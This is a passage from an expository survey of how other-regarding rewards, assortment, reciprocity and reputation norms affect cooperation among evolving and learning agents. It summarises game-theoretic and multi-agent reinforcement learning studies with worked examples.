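In the donation game, r and w have the same threshold, c/b. In both cases, cooperating is worthwhile if a certain fraction of the partner's benefit exceeds the cost. For w, that fraction is the share of the benefit that counts in the agent's training reward, and for r, it is the share that goes to the agent's own type beyond what random matching would give it.

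The weight determines what an agent learns to do, whereas assortment determines which type leaves more copies:

| | r = 0 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Nearly all have w = 0** | Most defect; a few agents with w = 0.5 die out | Most defect; a few agents with w = 0.5 spread |
| **Nearly all have w = 0.5** | Most cooperate; a few selfish agents spread | Most cooperate; a few selfish agents die out |

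A selfish learner defects even at r = 0.5. Its action in a match does not affect its partner's type, so defecting still earns it 1 more than cooperating. Assortment has an effect only when agents with different rewards compete.

Nor does w have to equal r in this game. At r = 0.4, selection supports any weight above 1/3.

### Homo moralis

Alger and Weibull ask which preferences selection favours in other games when agents cannot see each other's preferences. Consider a rare newcomer that takes action x in a population where everyone else takes action y. It meets another newcomer with probability r and an established agent with probability 1 − r. If π(x, y) is the material payoff from playing x against y, the newcomer earns on average

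(1 − r) × π(x, y) + r × π(x, x).

If the established agents already maximise this expression, no newcomer can do better by acting differently. Alger and Weibull therefore define a type they call *homo moralis*, whose utility is

(1 − κ) × π(x, y) + κ × π(x, x).

The second term is the payoff the agent would get if its partner acted the same way, and κ, the degree of morality, is the weight on that term. An agent with κ = 0 is selfish. An agent with κ = 1, called *homo kantiensis* after Immanuel Kant, always does what would be best if both did it.

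Their main theorem is that selection favours κ = r. If *homo moralis* with this κ always has a single best action, it is evolutionarily stable against every type that would act differently as a rare newcomer. If every kind of preference can arise, other types are unstable when they settle on a single action that *homo moralis* with κ = r would not. The proof covers symmetric two-player games and takes the matching process as given.

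In the donation game, cooperating raises this utility by κb − c, so κ has the same threshold as w. But an other-regarding term depends on what the partner actually receives, whereas *homo moralis* considers what would happen if the partner did the same.

In the stag hunt, an agent that expects its partner to hunt hare will hunt hare too, however much weight it puts on the partner's payoff. With the same expectation, *Homo moralis* gets a utility of 4κ from hunting stag (4 is the payoff from a joint stag hunt) and 3 from hunting hare, so it hunts stag whenever κ is above 0.75. When κ = r, selection favors the same choice, because a few stag hunters among hare hunters earn 4r on average, which exceeds 3 when r is above 0.75. Strong assortment can thus remove the inefficient outcome in which everyone hunts hare, which no weight on others' payoffs can do.

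*Homo moralis* does worse when the best outcome needs partners to act differently. In an example that the economist Ariel Rubinstein suggested to Alger and Weibull, two agents each choose A or B. If they choose differently, the one that chose A gets 2 and the other gets 1. If both choose B, they get nothing. If both choose A, each gets 0.5, though any number between 0 and 1 would do. In a country where everyone chooses A, a selfish visitor chooses B, which gives it 1 and its host 2. A visitor with w = 1 does the same. *Homo kantiensis* chooses A with probability 0.6, because that would be best if both agents did so. On average it gets 0.7 and its host gets 1.1, for a total of 1.8 instead of 3.

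### Efficiency when assortment is partial

In the donation game, any r above 1/3 leads to full cooperation, so partial assortment is enough for efficiency. In other games, cooperation increases gradually with r. Alger and Weibull use a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 7 and its partner 2. *Homo moralis* always defects when κ is 1/4 or less and always cooperates when κ is 2/3 or more. Between these values it mixes the two, and at κ = 0.5 it cooperates two thirds of the time, so each agent gets 4.56 on average instead of 5.

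When agents choose how much effort or money to contribute, they can fall short of the efficient outcome at every r below 1. If both agents in such a game settle on the same amount, an agent with w = r chooses the same amount as *homo moralis* with κ = r, so selection can favour an ordinary other-regarding term. In the Bester and Güth effort game with k = 0.5 and m = 1, assortment of r = 1/3 leads to a weight of 1/3, the same weight that visible preferences led to. At r = 0.8 each agent earns 0.496, close to the efficient payoff of 0.5.

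In the Cournot market, visible preferences led to spite, with each seller putting a weight of −1/3 on the other's profit. When preferences are hidden and assortment is 1/3, the weight becomes +1/3. Each seller then produces 0.3, and their joint profit is 0.24, compared with 0.222 for selfish sellers. Assortment favours a positive weight because an agent that harms its partner is often harming its own type.

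Agents that play several games may meet their own kind more often in some games than in others. Alger and Weibull predict that these agents will evolve a separate degree of morality for each game, for example a high one within the family and a low one in an anonymous market. This prediction assumes that there is no penalty for keeping separate degrees of morality, an assumption that DiGiovanni and colleagues do not make.

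### Offspring that stay near their parents

Grund, Waloszek and Helbing (2013), in *How Natural Selection Can Create Both Self- and Other-Regarding Preferences*, simulated selection on the weight agents give to others' payoffs. They placed 540 agents on a grid of 900 cells, where each agent played a prisoner's dilemma with every agent in the eight surrounding cells. Each player got 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 1.1 and the cooperator lost 1. Each agent inherited a "friendliness" between 0 and 1, which was the weight it gave to its neighbours' payoffs. It gave the remaining weight to its own. A friendliness of 0.5 corresponds to w = 1.

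In every period, each agent chose the action that would have given it the highest utility against its neighbours' previous actions. Then about 5 per cent of agents died and were replaced by offspring of the survivors. Survivors with higher material payoffs were more likely to reproduce. A newborn usually inherited its parent's friendliness, but 5 per cent mutated, and four in five of those became less friendly than the parent. All agents started selfish and defecting.

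When every newborn took the empty cell nearest its parent, friendliness and cooperation stayed low at first, then rose sharply within a few generations. When newborns went to random empty cells, selfishness prevailed. Grund and colleagues varied the share of newborns that stayed close and ran each setting 100 times. When enough stayed close, other-regarding preferences spread even when the payoff for exploiting a cooperator was about 1.3.

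The speed of the change depends on the game. In this game, an agent cooperates unconditionally if its friendliness is above 0.476 (w = 0.91). An agent with friendliness between 0.048 (w = 0.05) and 0.476 cooperates only if enough of its neighbours did so in the previous period. One unconditional cooperator born among such agents can therefore set off a cascade of cooperation. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, both thresholds are w = 1/3, so no agent with a fixed weight cooperates conditionally and no cascade can occur.

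The mutation rule also helps cooperation. As long as everyone defects, moderately friendly agents earn the same as selfish ones, so selection favors neither. Mutation alone would bring average friendliness to 0.2, well above the level needed for conditional cooperation. Cooperation still failed with random placement, so friendly mutants were not enough without clustering.

### Learners with fixed neighbours

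Placing selfish learners on a grid is not enough to make them form such clusters. In *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ren, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained 400 agents that each played against four fixed neighbours. Each agent received 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. When the reward was 1.1 for exploiting a cooperator and −0.1 for being exploited, none of the ordinary learners cooperated by the end of training. Even when the reward for being exploited was 0, less than a quarter did.

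In Grund and colleagues' model, neighbours are alike because successful agents fill nearby cells with copies of themselves. A learner instead adjusts to its own reward, so a selfish learner surrounded by cooperators learns to exploit them.

Ren and colleagues then had agents learn to rate their neighbours, and these ratings changed the neighbours' rewards:

training reward = β × payoff + (1 − β) × reputation × payoff.

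Reputation runs from 0 to 1. If β were 0.5, for example, an agent with a reputation of 0 that earned 1.3 by exploiting a cooperator would receive a reward of only 0.65, while a cooperator with a reputation of 1 would receive its full payoff of 1. The table shows the share of agents that cooperated after training.

| | Exploiting pays 1.1, being exploited costs 0.1 | Exploiting pays 1.3, being exploited costs 0.3 |
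|---|---|---|
| No reputation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Agents see reputations, rewards unchanged | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Reputation changes rewards | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Defectors spread at first. As the ratings became more accurate, cooperators formed clusters that resisted defectors and then expanded. So the clusters resulted partly from the changed rewards, and the experiment does not show how much the clusters contributed on their own. The reputation term isn't other-regarding, because it scales an agent's own payoff and doesn't include anyone else's.

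### Agents that choose their partners

*Enhancing Cooperation through Selective Interaction and Long-term Experiences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ren and Zeng, 2024) let agents refuse to play. Each of 900 agents on a grid had two neural networks, one for choosing which of its four neighbours to play with and one for choosing whether to cooperate. Two neighbours played only if both agreed to, and an agent had to take the same action towards all its partners. Both networks received the agents' actions over the last four rounds. Training lasted 60,000 steps, and the researchers repeated each experiment five times.

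When exploiting a cooperator yielded a reward of 1.20, compared with 1 for mutual cooperation, 98.7 per cent of agents ended up cooperating. Cooperators received 3.52 on average and defectors 1.44. The agents began to sort themselves in the first ten training episodes, when neighbouring cooperators played each other 77 per cent of the time and neighbouring defectors only 45 per cent. Agents that learned whether to cooperate but not whom to play did worse.

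The success was limited to mild dilemmas. At a payoff of 1.26 for exploiting a cooperator, only 29.4 per cent cooperated. An exploited cooperator also lost nothing in this game, whereas it loses 1 in the donation game. Cooperation also depended on memory. With information about only the latest round, cooperation was 64 per cent at a payoff of 1.20 and 19 per cent at 1.22.

Nor did the agents learn from their own experience alone. Their training reward compared their payoff with the population's average payoff for the action they had not taken, which an independent learner would not normally know. And since they chose partners by their past actions, the experiment does not show that partner choice favours a particular reward. (Wang, Hughes and colleagues instead had the training system match agents by how cooperative they had been.)

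*Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2026) is a theoretical study of which preferences survive when agents choose their partners. Wang and Wu assume that matches are stable, meaning that no two agents would both prefer to leave their partners and play each other. Partners can also agree to draw lots to decide who takes which role.

Under these conditions, no fixed weight w, from 0 (only the agent's own payoff) to 1 (only the pair's total payoff), does well in every game. Selfish agents can get stuck in inefficient play, while agents with w = 1 play efficiently but accept too small a share. For example, if the best outcome gives one partner 9 and the other 1, an agent with w = 1 accepts the 1 because its reward is the total of 10, and the partner that takes the 9 leaves more copies.

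Wang and Wu identify two kinds of preference that avoid both problems when types are visible. An agent with the first kind puts efficient play first and, among efficient outcomes, prefers a higher payoff for itself. If it receives only 1, it can leave, find another agent like itself and draw lots for the roles, which gives each an average of 5. An agent with the second kind, which they call parochial efficient, values only matches with its own type and then maximises the pair's total payoff.

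A constant w cannot express either preference. The parochial type's reward depends on who the partner is, much as a secret-handshake user's behaviour does. Assortment makes the handshake easier to establish. In a population of defectors, rare handshake users with perfect recognition earn 2r on average. If r is above 0.005, this would outweigh the complexity penalty of 0.01 that kept them out under random matching.

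### Rewards weighted by similarity

*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé, 2025) proposes giving each agent an artificial genotype, a list of numbers representing genes. An agent's training reward is its own payoff plus every other agent's payoff, each multiplied by the fraction of genes the two share. Agents with genotypes 1111 and 1110 share three genes out of four, so each gives the other's payoff a weight of 0.75. The weight differs from partner to partner, and two agents cooperate when their similarity exceeds c/b.

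The researchers tested the reward with Q-learners in two sets of prisoner's dilemmas. In the first, each of 64 agents had a different genotype, covering every combination of six genes with two variants each. Agents could tell opponents apart but could not see their genes, and they learned a separate action for each opponent. They learned to cooperate with opponents whose similarity to them was above c/b. With ordinary selfish rewards, they all defected.

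The second test used eight communities of eight agents. All agents in a community shared one genotype, and each agent had to use the same action with all its neighbours. Cooperation was more common when b was larger relative to c and when more of an agent's neighbours came from its own community. Some agents cooperated even with selfish rewards.

These tests show that Q-learners follow the reward they receive. They don't show that the reward would survive selection, because the genotypes never changed and no agent reproduced. Rosseau and colleagues plan a test with reproduction and mutation in Neural MMO, a game world where agents gather food and water and can fight.

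Selection could well undo some of the observed cooperation. Assortment, r, measures only similarity beyond what chance would produce. In the first test, two random agents share half their genes, so an agent gives a random partner a weight of 0.5 even though r is zero. With two equally common variants of each gene, agents that share a fraction h of their genes have r = 2h − 1. For b = 3 and c = 1, the reward leads to cooperation when h is above 1/3, but Hamilton's rule requires h to be above 2/3. If agents reproduced in proportion to their material payoffs, genes that made them help partners with h between 1/3 and 2/3 would tend to decline.

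### Fakes, copies and closed groups

Sorting by a visible mark works only while few selfish agents carry it. Suppose half the population cooperates, all cooperators carry a mark, and marked agents play only each other. If a fifth of the selfish agents carry the mark, cooperators meet each other 83 per cent of the time, selfish agents as a whole meet a cooperator 17 per cent of the time, and r is 0.67. If half the selfish agents carry it, r falls to 1/3 and cooperators lose their advantage. As with faked preferences, a mark stops working if selfish agents can copy it without reducing their payoff, because a marked selfish agent earns 1 more than a cooperator that draws partners from the same pool.

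Wang and Wu find that parochial efficient preferences can prevail even when agents see only labels, not types. In every stable outcome, agents pair up with others of the same label, and play is efficient within any label that may include parochial efficient agents. In the donation game, such a label cannot also include selfish agents, since they would defect. However, the result describes only outcomes that are already stable. Wang and Wu suggest informally that agents could reach such outcomes by observing what others do after changing partners and refining the labels accordingly. This would not work if agents faking their type behaved well until the labels were settled.

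Copies of one model that play only each other have r = 1. If a designer scores each policy by its payoff against a copy of itself, a policy that cooperates in the donation game scores 2 and one that defects scores 0, so selection favours cooperation even if the training reward is selfish. But if each copy learns separately and treats the other's behaviour as given, both still learn to defect. A shared origin produces cooperation only if selection or learning takes into account that changing one copy also changes the other.

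A model can be common without having any assortment. If 90 per cent of agents are copies of one model and matching is random, copies and rivals both meet a copy 90 per cent of the time, so r is zero.

Even at r = 1, identical agents may be unable to divide up roles. In a one-step version of Escape Room, five copies that choose independently and all pull the lever with the same probability can expect at most about 6.6 in total, compared with the optimum of 17. Alger and Weibull show how a lottery solves this problem in Rubinstein's game. If the lottery first assigns the two roles, a pair of *homo kantiensis* agents can choose different actions and earn 1.5 each on average, compared with 0.9 without the lottery.

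Assortment can also help a group whose cooperation harms others. In the Cournot market, with assortment of 1/3, the sellers together gain 0.018 but the buyers lose 0.042. At r = 1, selection leads to the full cartel.

Agents can also harm others in the same population. Parochial efficient agents maximise the total payoff of a pair and ignore the payoffs of everyone outside it. Rosseau and colleagues predict a similar split for their similarity-weighted reward. In their example, type A shares 60 per cent of its genes with both B and C, while B and C share only 20 per cent with each other. When food is scarce, A may cooperate with both while B and C attack each other. They suggest that A might then mediate, or side with one to eliminate the other, but they have not tested either possibility.

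## Reciprocity: rewards that make cooperation conditional

Assortment helps cooperators by changing whom they meet. Reciprocity can support cooperation even under random matching, if what an agent does now affects how others treat it later. In direct reciprocity, an agent's cooperation depends on how its current partner has treated it. In indirect reciprocity, the agent's cooperation depends on the partner's reputation for how it has treated others.

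### The repeated donation game

Suppose two agents play the donation game repeatedly, and after each round there is a chance δ of another. One agent plays tit-for-tat, which means that it cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. If a selfish partner defects once, it saves c. In the next round, if there is one, tit-for-tat defects and the partner loses b. The partner can then restore cooperation by cooperating itself. Defecting therefore gains c and costs δb on average, so a selfish agent does better to cooperate when

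δ > c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, δ must exceed 1/3, so the pair must expect to play more than 1.5 rounds. At δ = 0.9 they play ten rounds on average. Against tit-for-tat, always cooperating then earns 20 in total, and always defecting earns 3.

This is the same threshold as for w and r. Here the fraction δ of the benefit comes back to the agent itself, so its reward needs no other-regarding term. If it has one, the two effects combine. An agent with weight w does better to cooperate with tit-for-tat when

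(w + δ) / (1 + wδ) > c/b.

The denominator appears because a partner that retaliates also saves its own cost, and an other-regarding agent counts that saving as a gain. When w and δ are both 0.2, neither alone reaches the threshold of 1/3, but together they give 0.385. Agents that expect to meet again can therefore cooperate with a smaller weight on each other's payoffs.

Mutual defection remains stable at every δ, because an agent that cooperates with a constant defector only loses by it. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2022) lists four kinds of symmetric equilibrium for players that remember one round. The players may both cooperate, both defect, take turns cooperating, or use "equalizers", strategies that fix the partner's payoff whatever the partner does.

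Repetition thus turns the dilemma into something like a stag hunt. At δ = 0.9, two tit-for-tat players earn 20 each, while a tit-for-tat player that meets a constant defector loses 1. In a population of these two types, tit-for-tat spreads if its share exceeds 1/18, or about 5.6 per cent, and dies out below that. Selfish learners that begin by defecting have no incentive to leave mutual defection, so something in their rewards, learning algorithm or training partners must move them toward cooperation.

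### Evolving a reward for each outcome

Dridi and Akçay (2016) asked in *Learning to cooperate* which rewards evolve when agents learn in repeated games. In their model, random pairs play the donation game for many rounds. Each agent inherits four reward values, one for each outcome of a round. After a round, the agent multiplies the value for that outcome by a learning rate and adds the result to a score for the action it took. It then chooses the action with the higher score more often. Fitness is the average material payoff once learning has settled.

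Because rewards add up in the scores, any positive reward makes an agent more likely to repeat its action, even if the other action would have earned a higher reward. A pair can therefore settle on a fixed outcome only if it gives both agents positive rewards. The learning rate falls over time, so chance events in early rounds can decide which of these outcomes the pair settles on.

Dridi and Akçay first compared four types of reward:

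| Type | Both cooperate | Only the agent cooperates | Only the partner cooperates | Neither cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | + | − | + | 0 |
| Other-regarding | + | + | − | − |
| Manipulator | + | − | + | − |
| Defection-seeking | − | − | + | + |

The realistic type's rewards have the same signs as the material payoffs, so this type includes ordinary selfish agents. Dridi and Akçay call the last type "Selfish", but it receives a positive reward for mutual defection, where its own payoff is 0, and a negative reward for mutual cooperation, where its own payoff is 2.

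Two realistic agents settle on either mutual cooperation or mutual defection. When a realistic agent meets a defection-seeking one, it receives a negative reward when exploited, so it learns to defect and both earn nothing. A few realistic agents can spread in a population of defection-seekers because they lose nothing to defection-seekers in the long run and sometimes cooperate with each other, so the defection-seeking type is never evolutionarily stable in this comparison.

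Manipulators always learn to cooperate with each other. Against a constant defector, both of a manipulator's actions bring negative rewards, so it switches between them. If its reward is −3 for being exploited and −1 for mutual defection, it cooperates a quarter of the time. The defector then earns 0.75, while a manipulator paired with another manipulator earns 2. Defectors can invade only if manipulators cooperate with them more than two thirds of the time. A reward scheme that favors mutual cooperation is therefore stable if it also includes a large enough penalty for being exploited.

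Other-regarding agents in this model learn to cooperate with everyone, including defectors, so each of the other types can invade them. They can persist only alongside realistic agents, and only if mixed pairs reach mutual cooperation more often than pairs of realistic agents do. Suppose pairs of realistic agents reach mutual cooperation 40 per cent of the time, while mixed pairs reach it 70 per cent of the time and otherwise end with the realistic agent exploiting the other. A rare other-regarding agent then earns 1.1, compared with 0.8 for the realistic agents. Its type spreads to half the population, where both types earn 1.55. A defection-seeker would earn 1.5 there, so it narrowly fails to invade. If mixed pairs reached mutual cooperation only 55 per cent of the time, a rare other-regarding agent would earn 0.65 and its type would die out.

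Dridi and Akçay then let all four numbers evolve freely between −10 and 10 in simulated populations of 2,000, with 150 rounds per game and b/c between 2 and 8. The number for being exploited was positive only 11 to 28 per cent of the time and averaged between −3.0 and −4.8. The number for mutual cooperation was positive 56 to 59 per cent of the time but averaged at most 1.3. The number for mutual defection had the highest average, although mutual defection has a lower payoff than mutual cooperation. Agents that find mutual defection rewarding learn to defect against defectors, which protects them from exploitation.

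Defection-seeking rewards still prevailed 15 to 20 per cent of the time at every b/c ratio. Only two of the five other common types could invade them, and the more frequent invader became rarer as b/c rose. In games of ten rounds, defection-seeking rewards were the most common at every ratio, because conditional cooperators had too little time to learn to defect against them.

In further simulations, rewards had to follow a formula with a weight on the partner's payoff, a weight on the product of both payoffs and a term for the gap between them. The weight on the partner's payoff, which corresponds to w, stayed negative on average but moved closer to zero as b/c rose. Above a certain b/c, the weight on the product rose from near zero to about 0.5. Dridi and Akçay add a constant to each payoff before multiplying, so for b = 3 and c = 1 the product is 25 if both cooperate, 12 if only one does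 and 9 if neither does. With this term, the partner's payoff matters more when the agent's own payoff is high.

However, this other-regarding term did not make mutual cooperation more common. At high ratios, all four outcomes usually brought positive rewards, so pairs could settle on any of them. Mutual defection was replaced by one-sided cooperation as it became rarer.

### Alternating between efficiency and fairness

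McAvoy and colleagues designed a learning rule that uses two other-regarding objectives and call it fairness-mediated team learning. An agent's strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Learning proceeds in small steps:

1. The agent changes one of its probabilities at random by up to 0.1.
2. It compares the payoffs that the old and new strategies would bring against its partner's current strategy.
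3. With probability ω, it keeps the change only if the sum of the two payoffs rises. Otherwise, it keeps the change only if the gap between them narrows.

A selfish learner follows the same steps but keeps a change only if its own payoff rises. The probability of aiming for efficiency depends on the current gap d between the agents' average payoffs per round:

ω = exp(−d² / (2σ²)).

The constant σ sets how much inequality the agent tolerates. For the donation game, the researchers chose σ = 0.1. With this value, the agent always tries to raise the total payoff when the payoffs are equal. It does so 61 per cent of the time when they differ by 0.1, 14 per cent at 0.2 and 1 per cent at 0.3.

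They ran 100,000 simulations from random strategies, with b = 2, c = 1 and δ = 0.999. When both agents were selfish learners, about 6 per cent of runs ended in mutual cooperation and most of the others in mutual defection. When one agent used the new rule, most runs ended in mutual cooperation. The improvement was largest when b was only slightly higher than c, where selfish pairs rarely cooperate.

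One such learner can also lead a selfish partner out of mutual defection. Two selfish learners never escaped it in the simulations. At first, the payoffs are equal, so the learner accepts changes that raise the total and begins to cooperate occasionally. This lowers its payoff below its partner's, so it then accepts changes that narrow the gap, such as cooperating less after the partner defects. Its cooperation becomes conditional, and once cooperating gives the selfish partner a higher payoff than defecting, the partner learns to cooperate too.

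The agent needs both objectives, raising the total payoff and narrowing the gap between the players' payoffs. An agent that only tries to raise the total, as one with w = 1 does, tends to cooperate unconditionally while its selfish partner defects. An agent that only tries to narrow the gap reaches equal but low payoffs. An agent that combines fairness with selfishness does about as well as a selfish learner paired with another selfish learner.

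### How quickly selection acts

Even against the new rule, a selfish learner earns at least as much as its partner. Its disadvantage comes from meeting other selfish learners, because those pairs usually end up defecting. A rare fairness-mediated learner can therefore spread if it earns more with selfish partners than selfish learners earn with each other.

Whether fairness-mediated learning displaces selfish learning depends on how long agents learn before selection compares their payoffs. In the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, McAvoy and colleagues found that selfish learning wins if selection acts after fewer than about 20 learning steps. By then, the fairness-mediated learner has started to give, but its partner has not yet learned to give in return. Between about 20 and 60 steps, whichever rule is already common wins. Beyond about 60 steps, fairness-mediated learning spreads even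 if only one agent in a thousand starts with it.

Learning rules must therefore change more slowly than the strategies they produce. In population-based training, copying the highest scorers too early could remove agents whose cooperation would have raised their scores later. The step counts apply only to this small model, since a neural network may need millions of updates to learn a comparable strategy.

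The new rule also worked in a prisoner's dilemma in which taking turns pays more than mutual cooperation. Selfish pairs usually failed to cooperate, but pairs with one fairness-mediated learner usually learned to take turns. In the stag hunt, the rule made bad outcomes less likely, but learners could not always escape them because hunting stag alone cannot raise the total payoff. In some games where selfish pairs already reach the highest total payoff but share it unequally, selfish learning can survive no matter how long agents learn, because fitness depends only on average payoff and a fairer division brings no advantage.

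The model assumes that an agent can judge correctly whether a change would raise the total payoff or narrow the gap between payoffs, which requires some knowledge of its partner's payoffs and strategy. The researchers also chose σ separately for each game, although they report similar results with σ = 0.25 for every game.

McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people played 60 rounds against a computer program without knowing it was one. A generous version of the program left participants at least as well off as itself, while an extortionate version took the larger share of any gains. Cooperating earned participants the most money against both. Participants in both treatments cooperated about 31 per cent of the time at first. By the end, they cooperated 85 per cent of the time with the generous program but only 33 per cent with the extortionate one. This fits a concern for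 fairness better than selfish learning, although each treatment had only 16 participants. The difference disappeared when participants knew they were playing a computer.

### Reputation and social norms

In a large population, an agent may not meet the same partner again for a long time, so other agents have to respond to what it did. Suppose agents cooperate only with partners of good reputation, and an agent that defects on a good partner has a bad reputation until it next cooperates with such a partner. If the next partner knows the agent's reputation with probability q, defecting raises the agent's payoff by c now but lowers its discounted future payoff by δqb on average. A selfish agent therefore cooperates when δq exceeds c/b. With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, partners must know each other's reputations more than 37 per cent of the time.

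A social norm is the rule that assigns reputations. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) classifies norms by the information they use. First-order norms use only what the acting agent did. Second-order norms also use the recipient's reputation, and third-order norms add the acting agent's own reputation. Smit and Santos (2024), in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, compare four well-known norms, which give the acting agent these reputations:

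| Norm | Refuses a bad agent | Refuses a good agent | Helps a bad agent | Helps a good agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image Scoring | bad | bad | good | good |
| Shunning | bad | bad | bad | good |
| Simple Standing | good | bad | good | good |
| Stern Judging | good | bad | bad | good |

When mistakes occur, it matters a great deal how observers judge an agent that refuses to help a bad partner. Suppose everyone tries to help good agents and refuse bad ones, 1 per cent of intended help fails, and observers assign the wrong reputation 1 per cent of the time. In the long run, 98 per cent of agents have a good reputation under Simple Standing or Stern Judging, but only 34 per cent do under Image Scoring or Shunning. Under those last two rules, an agent that refuses a bad partner gets a bad reputation itself, and so does the next agent that refuses to help it.

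These norms can sustain cooperation among agents whose rewards don't count the payoffs of others. An agent with w = 0.5 helps everyone, including those with a bad reputation. With b = 3, c = 1 and the error rates above, it earns about 1.87 per round under Stern Judging, compared with 1.94 for agents that help only those with a good reputation and 0.09 for agents that always defect. Under Simple Standing, which does not penalise helping an agent with a bad reputation, it earns 1.92. A fixed weight on others' payoffs is therefore only a slight disadvantage while most agents use reputations. But if more than roughly two thirds of the population helped everyone, defectors would earn more than anyone else.

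### Can learners use reputations?

Agents may fail to learn to cooperate even under a norm that makes cooperation stable. Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, trained ten Q-learners under one such norm, Stern Judging. Even at b/c = 10, cooperation reached only about 40 per cent. At b/c = 5, it was hardly higher than under an ineffective norm, although models in which agents imitate successful others predict about 70 per cent. Most agents learned to ignore reputations and defect, which is also an equilibrium under Stern Judging.

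Anastassacos and colleagues propose two remedies. The first includes some agents with a fixed strategy that rewards good reputations, so that the others learn the value of a reputation. The second adds to each agent's reward an amount proportional to what its strategy would earn against itself, much like the second term in the utility of *homo moralis*. Together, these remedies stabilised cooperation even when agents also had to learn how to assign reputations.

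Later findings for ordinary learners are more encouraging. *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chiva Gil, 2026) reports preliminary results for 500 Q-learners. The population learned to cooperate selectively under Stern Judging and Simple Standing, but collapsed into defection under the other norms tested. Cooperation spread quickly once enough agents used reputations, and this took fewer agents under Stern Judging than under Simple Standing. Chiva Gil attributes the difference from earlier findings to the learning algorithm and to what agents observe. For example, cooperation was more likely when the effective learning rate for an action depended on how often the agent took it.

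*Emergence of cooperation* (2026) describes another route to cooperation, in which reputation changes how learners use social information rather than directly rewarding cooperative acts.

### Norms that favour one's own group

Smit and Santos also studied populations with a majority of 90 per cent and a minority of 10 per cent. A norm could judge an agent's behaviour towards its own group and towards the other group by different rules, which gives 256 possible norms. They measured fairness as the average payoff of the worse-off group divided by that of the better-off group.

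They first calculated which combinations of norms and strategies are stable at b/c = 5. In the fairest and most cooperative outcomes, behaviour towards each group was always judged by Simple Standing or Stern Judging, though not necessarily the same one for both. Other norms could support an outcome in which the majority cooperated only among themselves and the minority always defected. If the majority always defected, the minority could not sustain cooperation even among themselves, because nine in ten of their encounters were with the majority.

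Applying the same rule to both groups did not guarantee cooperation, since everyone can be equally badly off. A norm that treated the groups differently could still produce fair cooperation if agents ignored group membership when deciding whom to help.

Smit and Santos then trained 50 Q-learners, 45 in the majority and five in the minority. They repeated the training 50 times under each norm at b/c = 10. Some norms that could support fair cooperation in theory often failed to produce it in training. Stern Judging and close variants came closest to the predicted levels. At lower b/c ratios, success depended heavily on how many agents started out helping only partners with good reputations.

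Relaxing the rule for outsiders could make cooperation less fair. In *Fairness and Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners through Indirect Reciprocity* (2024), a shorter companion paper, Smit and Santos combined Stern Judging within groups with Image Scoring between them. Some populations learned to cooperate fairly, but often only the majority benefited. Agents whose rewards ignored group membership learned to favour their own group because of how others assigned reputations.

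### Memory, mistakes and large groups

Direct reciprocity requires agents to recognise their partners, remember what those partners did and meet them again. An agent that can return under a new identity escapes retaliation. If both agents know which round is the last, a selfish agent gains by defecting in that round, and this also removes the reason to cooperate in the round before.

The incentive to cooperate weakens when agents wait longer to meet the same partner again. Suppose agents change partners at random after every round and each remembers only how others treated it. With b = 3 and c = 1, a selfish agent has reason to cooperate only if the population has at most 18 members when the game lasts ten rounds on average, or 198 when it lasts 100. Shared reputations remove this limit because any later partner can respond to a defection.

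Mistakes lower the payoffs of strict reciprocators. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns retaliating, and each earns an average of 1 per round instead of 2 until another mistake changes the pattern. If they forgive a third of defections, the retaliation ends after an average of two further defections. But forgiveness also weakens the deterrent, so δ must exceed 0.5 rather than 1/3 to keep a selfish partner cooperating.

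Reputation systems depend on agents agreeing about who is good. Smit and Santos assume that everyone knows every reputation, and they cite earlier work showing that private and incomplete information can undermine cooperation. Chiva Gil's experiments also use a central system, although he plans to replace it with messages between agents, some of which may be dishonest.

Reciprocity is harder in games with many players. As McAvoy and colleagues note, a player can punish a defector only by withholding cooperation from everyone. In the five-player public goods game with a multiplier of 2, if all players permanently stop contributing after anyone withholds, a selfish player has reason to contribute when δ exceeds 0.375. But if each player accidentally fails to contribute in 1 per cent of rounds, cooperation lasts about 20 rounds on average with five players and fewer than two with a hundred.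 The beam in Cleanup and Harvest can single out an offender, but using it greatly reduces the group's total reward.

Reputation could also single out offenders, but most of the theory covers encounters between two agents. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* says it is unclear which norms other than Image Scoring can promote cooperation in larger groups. In a game like Cleanup, observers would also have to judge an agent's behaviour over time, because an agent that is eating apples may be free riding or may have just finished cleaning the river.

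## Selecting reward terms by the results of the group

Assortment changes whom an agent meets, and reciprocity changes how partners respond to it. A designer who trains a whole population can also change the score used to select which agents, along with their reward terms, are copied. A reward term that lowers an agent's own payoff tends to disappear if the score is that payoff, but it can spread if the score is the total payoff of the agent's group.

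### Population-based training

A learning algorithm has settings that it does not adjust itself, such as the size of its learning steps. Engineers call these hyperparameters, and the weight on others' payoffs can be one of them. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced a way to improve such settings during training. They train many networks in parallel, and each goes through the same cycle:

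1. The network trains for a while with its current settings.
2. The system measures its performance, which serves as its fitness.
3. Once the network has trained long enough since its last change of settings, the system compares its fitness with that of the others. A network that is doing badly takes over the learned parameters and settings of a better one.
4. The system alters the copied settings at random, and training continues from there.

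A copy inherits what the better network has learned, so it does not start from scratch. The search takes no longer than a single training run, and the best settings can change as training proceeds.

The fitness measure can differ from the reward the networks learn from, although Jaderberg and colleagues say the two should be correlated.

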